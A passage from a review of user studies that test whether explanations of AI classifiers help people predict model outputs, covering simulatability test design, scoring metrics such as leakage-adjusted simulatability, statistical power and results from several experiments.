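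The attribution fits both readings, and a deletion test can't distinguish them because deleting "Mexican" removes the country and the food together. A counterfactual simulation test could distinguish them by changing "Mexican" to "Indian". If the classifier treats all national cuisines alike, its output will stay the same, and a reader who expected the particular country to matter will predict wrongly.

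Concept-based explanations can mislead in a different way. A method might correctly report that a classifier represented "whiskers" when it labelled a photograph of a cat as a carnivore. The reader will naturally assume that the cat's whiskers caused this, but the classifier may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. It would then behave the same way on a photograph with grass and no whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues find the same problem in a model's written explanations, such as "because it has whiskers". People can also misread a language model's reasoning text.

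Jacovi and colleagues' framework can help people find possible misreadings, but they did not test how often readers make them. The framework also differs from aligned faithfulness in treating faithfulness as useful but not necessary, since a reader might form a coherent mental model without it. By that standard, Rudin's false account of the model that predicts arrests succeeds until somebody compares two defendants who differ only in race. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation correct enough once people have searched sufficiently and found no contradiction, and they leave society and regulators to decide how long to search.

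### Overgeneralising from accurate explanations

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured how often people read too much into explanations that were completely accurate. The researchers trained two simple models, a logistic regression and a small decision tree, to predict whether a person had a high risk of diabetes. They chose simple models so that they could verify every explanation and rule out inaccuracy as the cause of any false conclusion a participant drew.

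The 200 participants were recruited online in the UK. Each worked with one type of model and saw four explanations. A bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall. A two-dimensional map showed how one person's prediction would change with two of the features, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). A counterfactual explanation stated a change that would have produced a different result, for example that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30. The fourth explanation was the model itself, shown as a tree or as a formula with a table of its weights.

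For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether the first was true or false but gave no basis for judging the second, so the correct answer for the second was always "cannot infer". For example, one statement claimed that raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk, but the bar chart showed only how much each feature mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

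Participants understood stated information fairly well in the map (85% correct) and the bar chart (68%), but less well in the counterfactual (53%) and the model itself (50%). They did much worse on unstated information. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times on average, although it was correct for four of their eight statements. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who correctly said they could not infer one.

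Some of these errors may have other causes. Some people may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like a failure to answer, and others may have answered from what they already knew. A person who has heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes might agree that it raises the model's prediction without consulting the bar chart. That would be closer to the belief projection described by Yang and colleagues than to a misreading of the chart, but the person would still be left with a belief about the model that the explanation doesn't support.

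*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* takes its title from a stronger claim, that people overgeneralise most from the explanations they understand best. The evidence for this is mixed. People overgeneralised significantly more from the bar chart and the map than from the counterfactual. But the model itself was the hardest explanation to understand, and people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the bar chart or the map. Participants who understood the stated information better were also not clearly worse at recognising what was unstated. The study gives good evidence that people overgeneralise from accurate explanations, but weaker evidence that ease of understanding is the reason.

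### Varying the accuracy of an explanation

Baer and colleagues tested how much an explanation's accuracy matters to readers by setting it at four exact levels. They generated wavy lines of 200 points and added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. A simulated AI labelled lines with an added peak "Class A" and lines with an added valley "Class B". The researchers simulated the AI because nobody can know for certain what the correct explanation of a real model would be. The lines had other bumps of similar size, so people could not easily tell which one mattered without help.

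A heatmap over each line marked the region the simulated AI had supposedly used. For one group, it covered exactly the right region, apart from some noise that made it look like a real feature attribution. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85, 70 or 55% of the region. At 70%, it missed about 9 of the region's 30 points and highlighted about 9 irrelevant ones beside the region. Even the fully correct heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where to look but not whether the line had a peak or a valley there.

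Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of one accuracy level. They predicted the label for 20 lines, learning the correct answer after each one, and then for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy without feedback | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
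| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People's accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than with fully correct heatmaps. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data fit both no drop and a drop of almost 15 percentage points. Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. They interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing and had little room to fall, so the levelling off may reflect the test more than how people use explanations.

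Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% of the predictions right, while most of the others stayed near 50%. Nobody who saw heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct scored above 75%. An accurate explanation therefore made good prediction possible but did not ensure it. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap when asked for the AI's rule, saying for instance that the AI focused on the hot areas. They may not have realised they were meant to look at the line under the heatmap.

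Some participants predicted well but had the wrong idea of the AI's rule. Of the 23 who scored at least 80% with correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or found the rule hard to put into words. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole barely beat guessing. Ratings of the explanation correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly hardly at all when they weren't.

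### Is misreading a matter of training?

One can reasonably argue that a good explanation should be defined without reference to its readers. If a test of faithfulness depended on its audience, the same method could pass in a hospital and fail in a bank, and developers could improve their scores by making explanations more persuasive. On this view, the method only needs to be faithful, and people have to learn to read its output, as doctors learn to read X-rays. Misreadings would then call for better training rather than a different method. Jacovi and colleagues themselves mention training programmes as a way to shape people's mental models of AI.

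The results of Baer and colleagues support part of this view. Hardly anyone learned the rule from heatmaps that were 70% correct, so accuracy matters however much attention is given to readers. Practice also helped the group with fully correct heatmaps, whose average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh practice trial. However, more than half of that group finished below 80% after 20 trials with feedback, even though the rule was as simple as peak or valley. The typical participant spent about 12 minutes on the whole study, so longer training might have helped more of them.

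In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people with more education were slightly better at recognising unstated information, doing so on about 0.17 more questions out of four for each level of education. A technical background and knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against training, because 79% of participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning and only seven people claimed even moderate knowledge. The researchers also did not teach anyone what the explanations left out. They doubt that a list of warnings would be practical, because any one explanation leaves out so much.

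Training also can't supply information that an explanation doesn't contain. An expert who saw "Mexican" marked in the restaurant review would not assume that the country mattered, and would answer "cannot infer". This is better than a false belief, but the expert would be no better able to predict the output for "Best Indian I've ever had!" A careful reader of the selector and predictor's explanation could learn to say only that the predictor received these words and no others. Training couldn't teach the reader to tell whether the highlight was a summary, because the mechanism doesn't ensure that it is one. The designer would have to change the method to remove that uncertainty.

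## How is a test of human understanding designed and scored?

People judge their own understanding of a model poorly, so researchers test that understanding by having them predict the model's outputs. But participants can predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation, such as knowing the right answer to the question or guessing well. Hase and Bansal designed a procedure that rules out most of these reasons, and later researchers have adapted it.

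### One test from start to finish

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each test covered one explanation method, such as LIME, and one of two neural networks. One network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten students took a second test with a different method and network.

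The forward simulation test has four phases. A participant first studies 16 inputs, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation. The participant then predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next, the participant studies the same 16 examples with explanations added. Finally, the participant predicts the outputs for the same new inputs a second time. The estimated effect of the explanations is the accuracy in the second round of predictions minus the accuracy in the first.

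The counterfactual test needs no study phase. Participants see an input, its true label and the model's output, and predict the model's output for an edited version of the input. They do this for up to 32 inputs, then repeat the task for the same inputs with an explanation of each original output.

Four features of this design each rule out a different way of scoring well without understanding the model. First, participants never see the explanation of an output while predicting it. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who saw one beside a test input could copy the answer. This problem is called label leakage. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explanation and prediction.

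This precaution can matter even when an explanation only highlights words in the input, because the choice of words can add information. Jacovi and Goldberg's classifier, for instance, usually beat chance at guessing labels from the positions of the highlighted words alone. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, considered the precaution unnecessary for such explanations. They used trained models as simulators (whoever or whatever makes the predictions) and gave them highlighted words from the test inputs, reasoning that words already in the input add no information.

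The round without explanations is the baseline. Participants who predict 76% of outputs correctly after reading explanations might have predicted 70% correctly without them, using common sense and the unexplained examples. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained.

Participants could also succeed by ignoring the model and answering the question themselves. The two networks were right about 81% and 83% of the time, so anyone who could tell a positive review from a negative one would have predicted most outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so always giving the true answer scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's output, so always predicting "no change" also scores 50%.

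Participants in a balanced test see far more mistakes than a user of the model would. In the study by Yang and colleagues, saliency maps raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when the AI was right. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, the average gain would be 5.5 points. With an AI that was right 83% of the time, the gains and losses would cancel out. A balanced test can show whether people have learned something about the model, but it is a poor way to estimate how much they would benefit in ordinary use.

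Finally, participants have to answer every question, because some methods produce explanations that apply to very few inputs. Anchor, for example, gives a rule under which the model nearly always returns the same output, and for one film review the only condition was that the text contained "bittersweet". If participants could skip every review without that word, the method would get a high score even though its rule covers very few reviews.

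### What the design leaves in

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But by then participants have studied the same examples twice and thought about every test question once. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement, while fatigue could mask some of it. To measure these effects, researchers would need a control group that completed both rounds without explanations. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by showing saliency maps to one group and not to another, but separate groups differ in ability, so this design usually needs more participants.

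Small groups can also improve by luck. Each combination of method and data had about four participants, and a group that did unusually badly in the first round would probably do better in the second, whatever it read in between. Hase and Bansal found that the largest improvements came from groups that had started above the overall average or, in one case, about one point below it, so recovery from bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

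Some participants in the forward test said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, which they couldn't look at while predicting. A low score could therefore mean that an explanation was unhelpful or just hard to remember. The counterfactual test avoids this problem by keeping the explanation on screen.

### Simulatability gain

The simplest score is the simulatability gain. If A₀ is accuracy without explanations and A₁ is accuracy with them, then

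gain = A₁ − A₀

Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If participants predict 70% of outputs correctly without an explanation and 76% with one, the gain is 6 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 30 points, so the normalised gain is 6/30, or 0.20. A score of 1 would mean that participants predicted every output correctly with the explanation, and a negative score means that they predicted less accurately with it than without it.

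The plain gain is misleading when tests differ in difficulty. A rise from 90% to 96% is also 6 points, but it removes 60% of the errors, so its normalised gain is 0.60. The normalised gain is itself misleading near the top of the scale. If participants already score 95%, each further point of accuracy adds 0.20 to it, so a few lucky answers can make a useless explanation look excellent. Losses look even larger, with a fall from 90% to 80% giving a score of −1.

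A score of 1 may also be impossible, because many language models give different answers when asked the same question twice, and no explanation can make a random answer predictable. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated how well a simulator would do if it always predicted the most common answer. The highest possible normalised gain was about 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other. Comparing their raw scores would favour the more consistent model, even if their explanations were equally good.

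Both scores are averages, so they don't show how often an explanation misled people. In the example with 70% and 76%, the explanation might have corrected six wrong predictions in every hundred and spoiled no correct ones, or it might have corrected 18 and spoiled 12. The second case would be much worse for a doctor relying on the explanation. In a test with two rounds, researchers can count the spoiled predictions and report them alongside the gain.

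The gain also depends on what participants see when they get no explanation. In the usual counterfactual test, they still see the model's answer to the original question. Mayne and colleagues tried a baseline in which simulators saw only the new question. With this baseline, the smallest of six models from one family had the largest gain, although it had scored lowest with the usual one. The model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so simulators learned a lot from seeing one answer.

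The simulator's biases also affect the result. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as simulators. When the explained model had kept its answer, these simulators wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time without explanations and 12 to 20% of the time with them. Some of the measured gain therefore came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict changes. A reader without that tendency might gain less from the same explanations.

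### Adjusting for leakage

Separating explained inputs from test inputs is awkward for a self-explanation, which is usually about one particular answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the explanation and the test input together and corrects for leakage afterwards. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and "exhaustion" is among the options. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", so a simulator could pick the answer from it without seeing the question.

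To detect such cases, they gave a simulator the explanation alone. If it predicted the model's output correctly, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

LAS = ½ · (average gain when the explanation leaks + average gain when it does not)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. For a single item, the gain is 1 if the simulator was right only with the explanation, −1 if it was right only without it, and 0 otherwise.

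The adjustment can reverse the verdict. One system explained its judgements about whether one sentence followed from another. With its explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the outputs correctly, but the LAS was −15.8 points. The explanations that didn't leak tended to lead the simulator to mispredict outputs it could have predicted from the input alone.

LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, however few explanations either contains. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 2 points, while the other 10 lower it by 20. The plain gain is −0.2 points, but the LAS is −9. Equal weighting is reasonable if the non-leaking cases are the informative ones, but it makes the score depend heavily on very few items when one group is small. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the explanations people wrote for the sentence task leaked, so the remaining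 3% had half the weight in the score.

The test for leakage is also crude. With three possible outputs, a simulator will sometimes guess the right one from an uninformative explanation, and the test will then count that explanation as leaking. The test also misses some leaks. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 items, they could guess the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that the automatic test had classed as non-leaking. The researchers also warn against comparing scores across datasets, because the scores depend on task difficulty.

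### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues avoid leakage by testing an explanation on new questions. A language model writes several questions related to the explanation, and human annotators decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. For instance, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about it. The researchers drop questions for which the explanation implies no answer. If n questions remain, then

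precision = (number of the n questions on which the model gives the implied answer) / n

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of the n questions)

Chen and colleagues also scored generality, because an explanation could be precise merely by being narrow. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so the questions it covers should be less alike. They measured similarity between questions in three ways, two based on shared words and one on a language model's numerical representation of the sentences.

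Precision has no baseline, so a precision of 80% might mean that the explanation was informative or that the answers were easy to predict without it. Chen and colleagues confirmed that precision can detect bad explanations. When they forced a model to defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that the score separates ordinary explanations from deliberately wrong ones, but not how much the ordinary ones help readers predict answers.

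Dropping the questions that an explanation doesn't answer also means that participants no longer have to answer every question. On the set of factual questions that Chen and colleagues used, annotators could draw an answer from the explanation for at most 59% of the questions written by language models. Precision is measured only on those questions, though a real user might still form expectations about the rest.

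The measured generality of an explanation depends partly on which program wrote the questions. On the same dataset, one measure of generality was 44 out of 100 when the questions came from an older program that ignored the explanation, and 73 when they came from two language models combined. Researchers can compare the generality of two explanations only if the questions for both came from the same source.

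### Choosing the changed inputs

The choice of changed inputs can decide the outcome of any counterfactual test. If the change is too small, participants can assume that the model's answer will stay the same and will usually be right, with or without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues add that changing one factor at a time can't show whether an explanation conveys how factors work together. Suppose a model treats chest pain as a warning sign only in older patients. A test that changed only young patients' chest pain would miss this.

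Automatic edits can also produce inputs that nobody would write. Hase and Bansal replaced words in film reviews with words of related meaning or use, generated 10,000 versions of each review, and picked one at random from those that had the output they needed. "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." They defend such inputs by arguing that a model will produce an output for any text, and people may want to predict it. That is a fair reason to include some of them, but a participant who fails to predict a response to gibberish may still have understood how the model handles real reviews.

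Other questions test knowledge instead of understanding. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a participant has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes would take too long. They acknowledge that a model that wrongly believes pigs are not omnivores could then lose a point even if it follows its own explanation consistently.

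Mayne and colleagues take the changed inputs from real data. For a patient's record, they look for another real record that differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain, so the changed input always describes a plausible patient. The method works best for data in tables, and researchers still have to choose how different the records may be. When Mayne and colleagues allowed larger differences, the normalised gain fell, so a study could get a higher score by allowing only small ones.

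Hong and Roth show how much the choice can matter. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to seven kinds of follow-up question, before and after seeing its explanations.

| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses an assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | No fixed pattern | 46% | 47% |
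| Written by GPT-3.5 | No fixed pattern | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | No fixed pattern | 58% | 58% |
| Replaces a key term | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Adds a relevant fact | The pet in question is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Changes a quantity word | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

Each row is based on 100 questions, so chance could easily explain the differences between the gains, but not the differences in difficulty. Using only questions with a changed quantity word would have left almost no room for improvement, and using only questions with a reversed assumption would have put the starting score below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing an assumption and replacing a key term both gave a gain of 4 points, but the normalised gain was 0.06 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

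Researchers can also let participants choose the changes. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited a text to reduce the model's confidence in its original label, and could immediately see how the model's output and the explanation changed. This task is close to the harder one that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, and it doesn't rely on test inputs chosen by the researchers. Because participants can also learn about the model by trial and error, a comparison group needs the same chance to experiment, but without explanations.

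### How many answers are enough?

A test with few answers can easily miss a useful explanation. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, describe the usual conventions, which are 80% power and a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. For two separate groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each group is about

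n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, accuracy without explanations was about 63%. To detect a rise to 68%, a study would need roughly 1,400 answers per group. A rise to 73% would take only about 340, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

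Testing the same people before and after is more efficient, since each person's second answer can be compared with their first. If a quarter of the answers changed between rounds, about 780 questions answered twice would be enough to detect the 5-point rise. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses in total, but they were comparing five methods, and each method's results for one type of test or data were based on only about 180 to 320 responses. The margins of error were between 8 and 13 points in either direction, so an explanation method that improved predictions by 5 points would probably have appeared not to work.

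These calculations assume answers are independent, which is rarely true when one person gives many. Baer and colleagues collected 1,020 answers from the group with fully correct heatmaps and 1,020 from the group with heatmaps that were 85% correct. The groups' accuracies differed by 6.5 points, which would have been clear evidence of a difference if the answers had been independent. The result was inconclusive because some participants worked out how to use the heatmap and got most answers right, while others kept guessing. Recruiting more people would have helped more than asking the same people more questions.

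Of the 220 user studies of explainable AI that Peters and Carman reviewed, 194 gave no reason for their number of participants. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. The studies that did give a reason tended to have more participants. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the median user study at leading venues such as CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, had 20 participants, and that three quarters had 46 or fewer.

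In the same paper, the researchers calculated in advance that they needed 37 people for one set of AI systems and 30 for another to detect weak agreement among participants about which systems they preferred. They recruited 50 for each set. When they found no strong preferences, they could reasonably conclude that any differences were subtle. Their numbers would not suit a prediction test, because ranking systems and predicting outputs are different tasks with different effects to detect.

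When a study has low power, a negative result is weak evidence against a small effect. Hong and Roth's volunteers improved by 2 points overall, and a study with separate groups would need about 9,200 answers per group to detect a rise that small reliably. Their result is compatible with a small benefit or none, and they acknowledge that their sample limits what they can say about small effects.

### Who takes part

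Hase and Bansal recruited students with some technical training because the explanations involved conditional probabilities. They also excluded two people who did badly on a screening test. Chen and colleagues hired online workers, who had to answer at least nine of 11 questions correctly before they could start. Screening removes people who misunderstood the task, but the results apply only to people who can pass it. If an explanation is meant for bank customers, the people who failed may be the most important group to study.

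Even carefully selected participants disagree. Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge each question. Agreement was moderate for factual questions and only fair when the model was choosing between two replies to a user. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the follow-up question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation implied an answer because it showed that the model compares lifespans, while others thought it implied nothing because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

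Peters and Carman point out that people with a background in computing or AI respond differently to explanations, partly because they may have seen heatmaps and importance scores before. A study of laypeople should therefore ask about such experience. They also found that 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general, and that 127 of those 150 had not justified their sample size. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends reporting the number of participants in each group, how the researchers recruited and rewarded them, and the exact statistical test. Readers can then judge how widely a result applies.

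### Why ratings are a separate measurement

Many studies also ask participants what they think of an explanation. Hase and Bansal used a seven-point scale for the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, although their data could not rule out a modest link. The confidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale after they read explanations, while their accuracy rose by only 2 points.

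Ratings can also be high for the wrong reason. When Hase and colleagues had online workers rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, and an explanation's LAS had little relationship to its rating. A developer who used these ratings to choose between systems would tend to pick the one whose explanations restated its answers most clearly.

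An explanation may score lower because it is informative. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes Rong and colleagues' review of 97 user studies, in which they warned that good explanations reveal a model's weaknesses and that users may then rate the explanation poorly because they dislike the model. The review also found that explanations make people more likely to believe they understand a model, while the effect on satisfaction was unclear.

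Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people may not read an explanation they find tedious, even if it would help them. But the timing of the question matters, because participants in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues rated their own understanding lower after seeing their test results.

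## Do explanations of classifiers help people predict them?

Explanations have helped people predict classifiers in some experiments, but not clearly in others. The largest gains mostly involved models that followed a short rule, such as telling huskies from wolves by the photograph's background. Text classifiers, which combine weak evidence from many words, have been harder to predict.

### Five methods compared

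Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchor, their prototype model, their decision boundary method, and a composite of all four. The decision boundary method edits an input one step at a time until the network's output flips, and shows the reader the steps. The 32 students predicted outputs for film reviews or income records, first without explanations and then with them.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The film and income columns each combine the forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two columns each combine the film and income data, so every answer is counted in two columns.

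| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average accuracy) | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

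Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME's gain on income records (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points) and the prototype model's gain in the counterfactual test (about 1 to 18 points).

This is weak evidence that either method works. If no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons would produce one significant result on average, and if they were independent, two or more would turn up about a quarter of the time. These comparisons overlap, so the exact probability is different. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 for all 20 or 0.005 for the ten in one grouping. The p-values were 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for the prototype model, so neither result meets either threshold. Hase and Bansal also advise caution because the intervals are wide.

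Students' accuracy rose with all five methods in the counterfactual test but fell with three of them in the forward test. Practice is unlikely to fully explain this difference, since students answered the same questions twice in both tests. In the counterfactual test, however, they could look at the explanation while predicting. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input.

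One of their examples shows how several methods can fail at once. The network labelled the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed to negative. After students had seen explanations, only seven of 13 answers were correct. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave the three replaced words weights below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so a reader would have expected the output to stay positive. Neither explanation showed students which words the positive label depended on, which they needed to know to predict the change.

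The students' ratings would have been a poor way to choose a method. For film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78 out of 7, but raised accuracy by only one point. For income records, the composite explanation had the second-highest rating but the smallest gain in accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise.

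### Letting people experiment with the model

Hase and Bansal's students could study only the examples they were given. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 173 online workers could also edit hotel reviews and watch the model's output change. The two models classified reviews as genuine or fake, and both were right almost 90% of the time. People are right only about 60% of the time, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. One model was linear and added up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural network for text.

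Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For every review, they guessed the model's output and then had three minutes to lower its confidence in that output by editing the text, without changing the guest experience the review described. During training, most groups saw highlighted words after guessing, while control groups did the same tasks without highlights. Nobody saw explanations during the test reviews. Each group had about 25 people. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

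No explanation clearly improved people's predictions. For the linear model, their accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with the word weights. For BERT, it was 57.1% without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with the four kinds the researchers tried. The researchers consider the result for the linear model especially discouraging because many people consider such models easy to interpret.

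The result doesn't rule out a useful gain, though. The estimated effect of the word weights was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7. The accuracy figures also include all 30 guesses, and participants made the first before they had seen any explanations. If they learned gradually, their average would understate what they knew by the end.

Some explanations did help people edit. To explain BERT, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate it on about 13,700 additional reviews, and the linear model's output matched BERT's 88% of the time. They gave one group of participants a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label in the linear model, along with highlights based on its weights. This group later flipped BERT's output on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the control group, even though the list was no longer on screen. They lowered BERT's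 confidence by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the control group.

Highlights from the imitation without the list led to a smaller improvement that was not significant at the 5% level. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients, another feature attribution method, helped people edit the test reviews. When people had seen the linear model's word weights, their edits lowered its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 in the control group. This difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but the interval in its table includes zero.

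Participants did pay attention to LIME. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most highlighted fifth of words 67% of the time. But edits to those words reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation.

Editing may be easier than predicting because it takes less knowledge of the model. Someone who has learned that "my" and "family" make a review look fake to the model can delete them. To predict the label of a new review, they also have to weigh those words against all the others. The paper therefore suggests that editing tasks can detect partial understanding that prediction tests miss.

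### Fewer features and visible formulas

If people struggle to combine many pieces of evidence, they should find it easier to predict a model that uses only a few. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online participants. The task was to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Some people had a model that used two features and others had one that used eight, and the formula was either visible or hidden. All of them saw the same apartments with the same eight features listed, and both models gave the same estimates after rounding. The two-feature formula was

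price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

so an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet came to $1,015,000, which the display rounded to $1.0 million.

The first experiment had about 250 people in each condition. They studied ten apartments and then guessed the model's estimates for new ones. People who could see the two-feature formula made much smaller errors than people in the other groups. The reported test statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations in people's average errors. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, gave a difference of about 1.0 standard deviations.

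These participants could calculate the answer from the formula on screen, so much of the gain reflects simulatability in Lipton's original sense. Some evidence suggests that they also learned the formula. In a pilot study, people in the two-feature group priced each apartment before they saw the model's estimate. Their prices were closer to the model's than those of other groups, presumably because they remembered the formula from earlier apartments.

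Seeing the formula helped people when they had two numbers to multiply, but those who saw the eight-feature formula made larger errors than any other group, including people who saw no formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the model when it was badly wrong. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-feature formula valued at about $1.5 million because it counted bathrooms but not bedrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated estimate than people who couldn't. The differences were fairly small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

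The researchers suggest two reasons. First, the numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout. Second, people who could see the two-feature formula had just worked out the model's high estimate, and may have stayed near it when giving their own price. Those who could not see a formula seem to have assumed, wrongly, that the model's estimate would reflect the layout. They predicted a lower estimate and then gave a lower price themselves, so predicting the model less accurately may have helped them correct its high estimate.

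Two more experiments suggest that this harm is avoidable. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they knew there was a model, and seeing its formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm reappeared except among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual layout.

Seeing the simple formula didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments either. They would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's estimates.

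Factors other than the number of features can also make an explanation hard to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote lists of rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could answer from experience. They varied the length of the lists, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing the input would change it. The researchers recorded speed, accuracy and how easy participants found the explanation.

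New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did in all three tasks, for both food and medicine. In an invented example, a list might define "festive" as "sunny and weekend" and then use "festive" in several rules. Each rule becomes shorter, but readers have to remember another idea. Everyone in these experiments had an explanation, so the results can help a designer choose between formats but don't show how much any of them improves prediction.

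### Heatmaps on photographs

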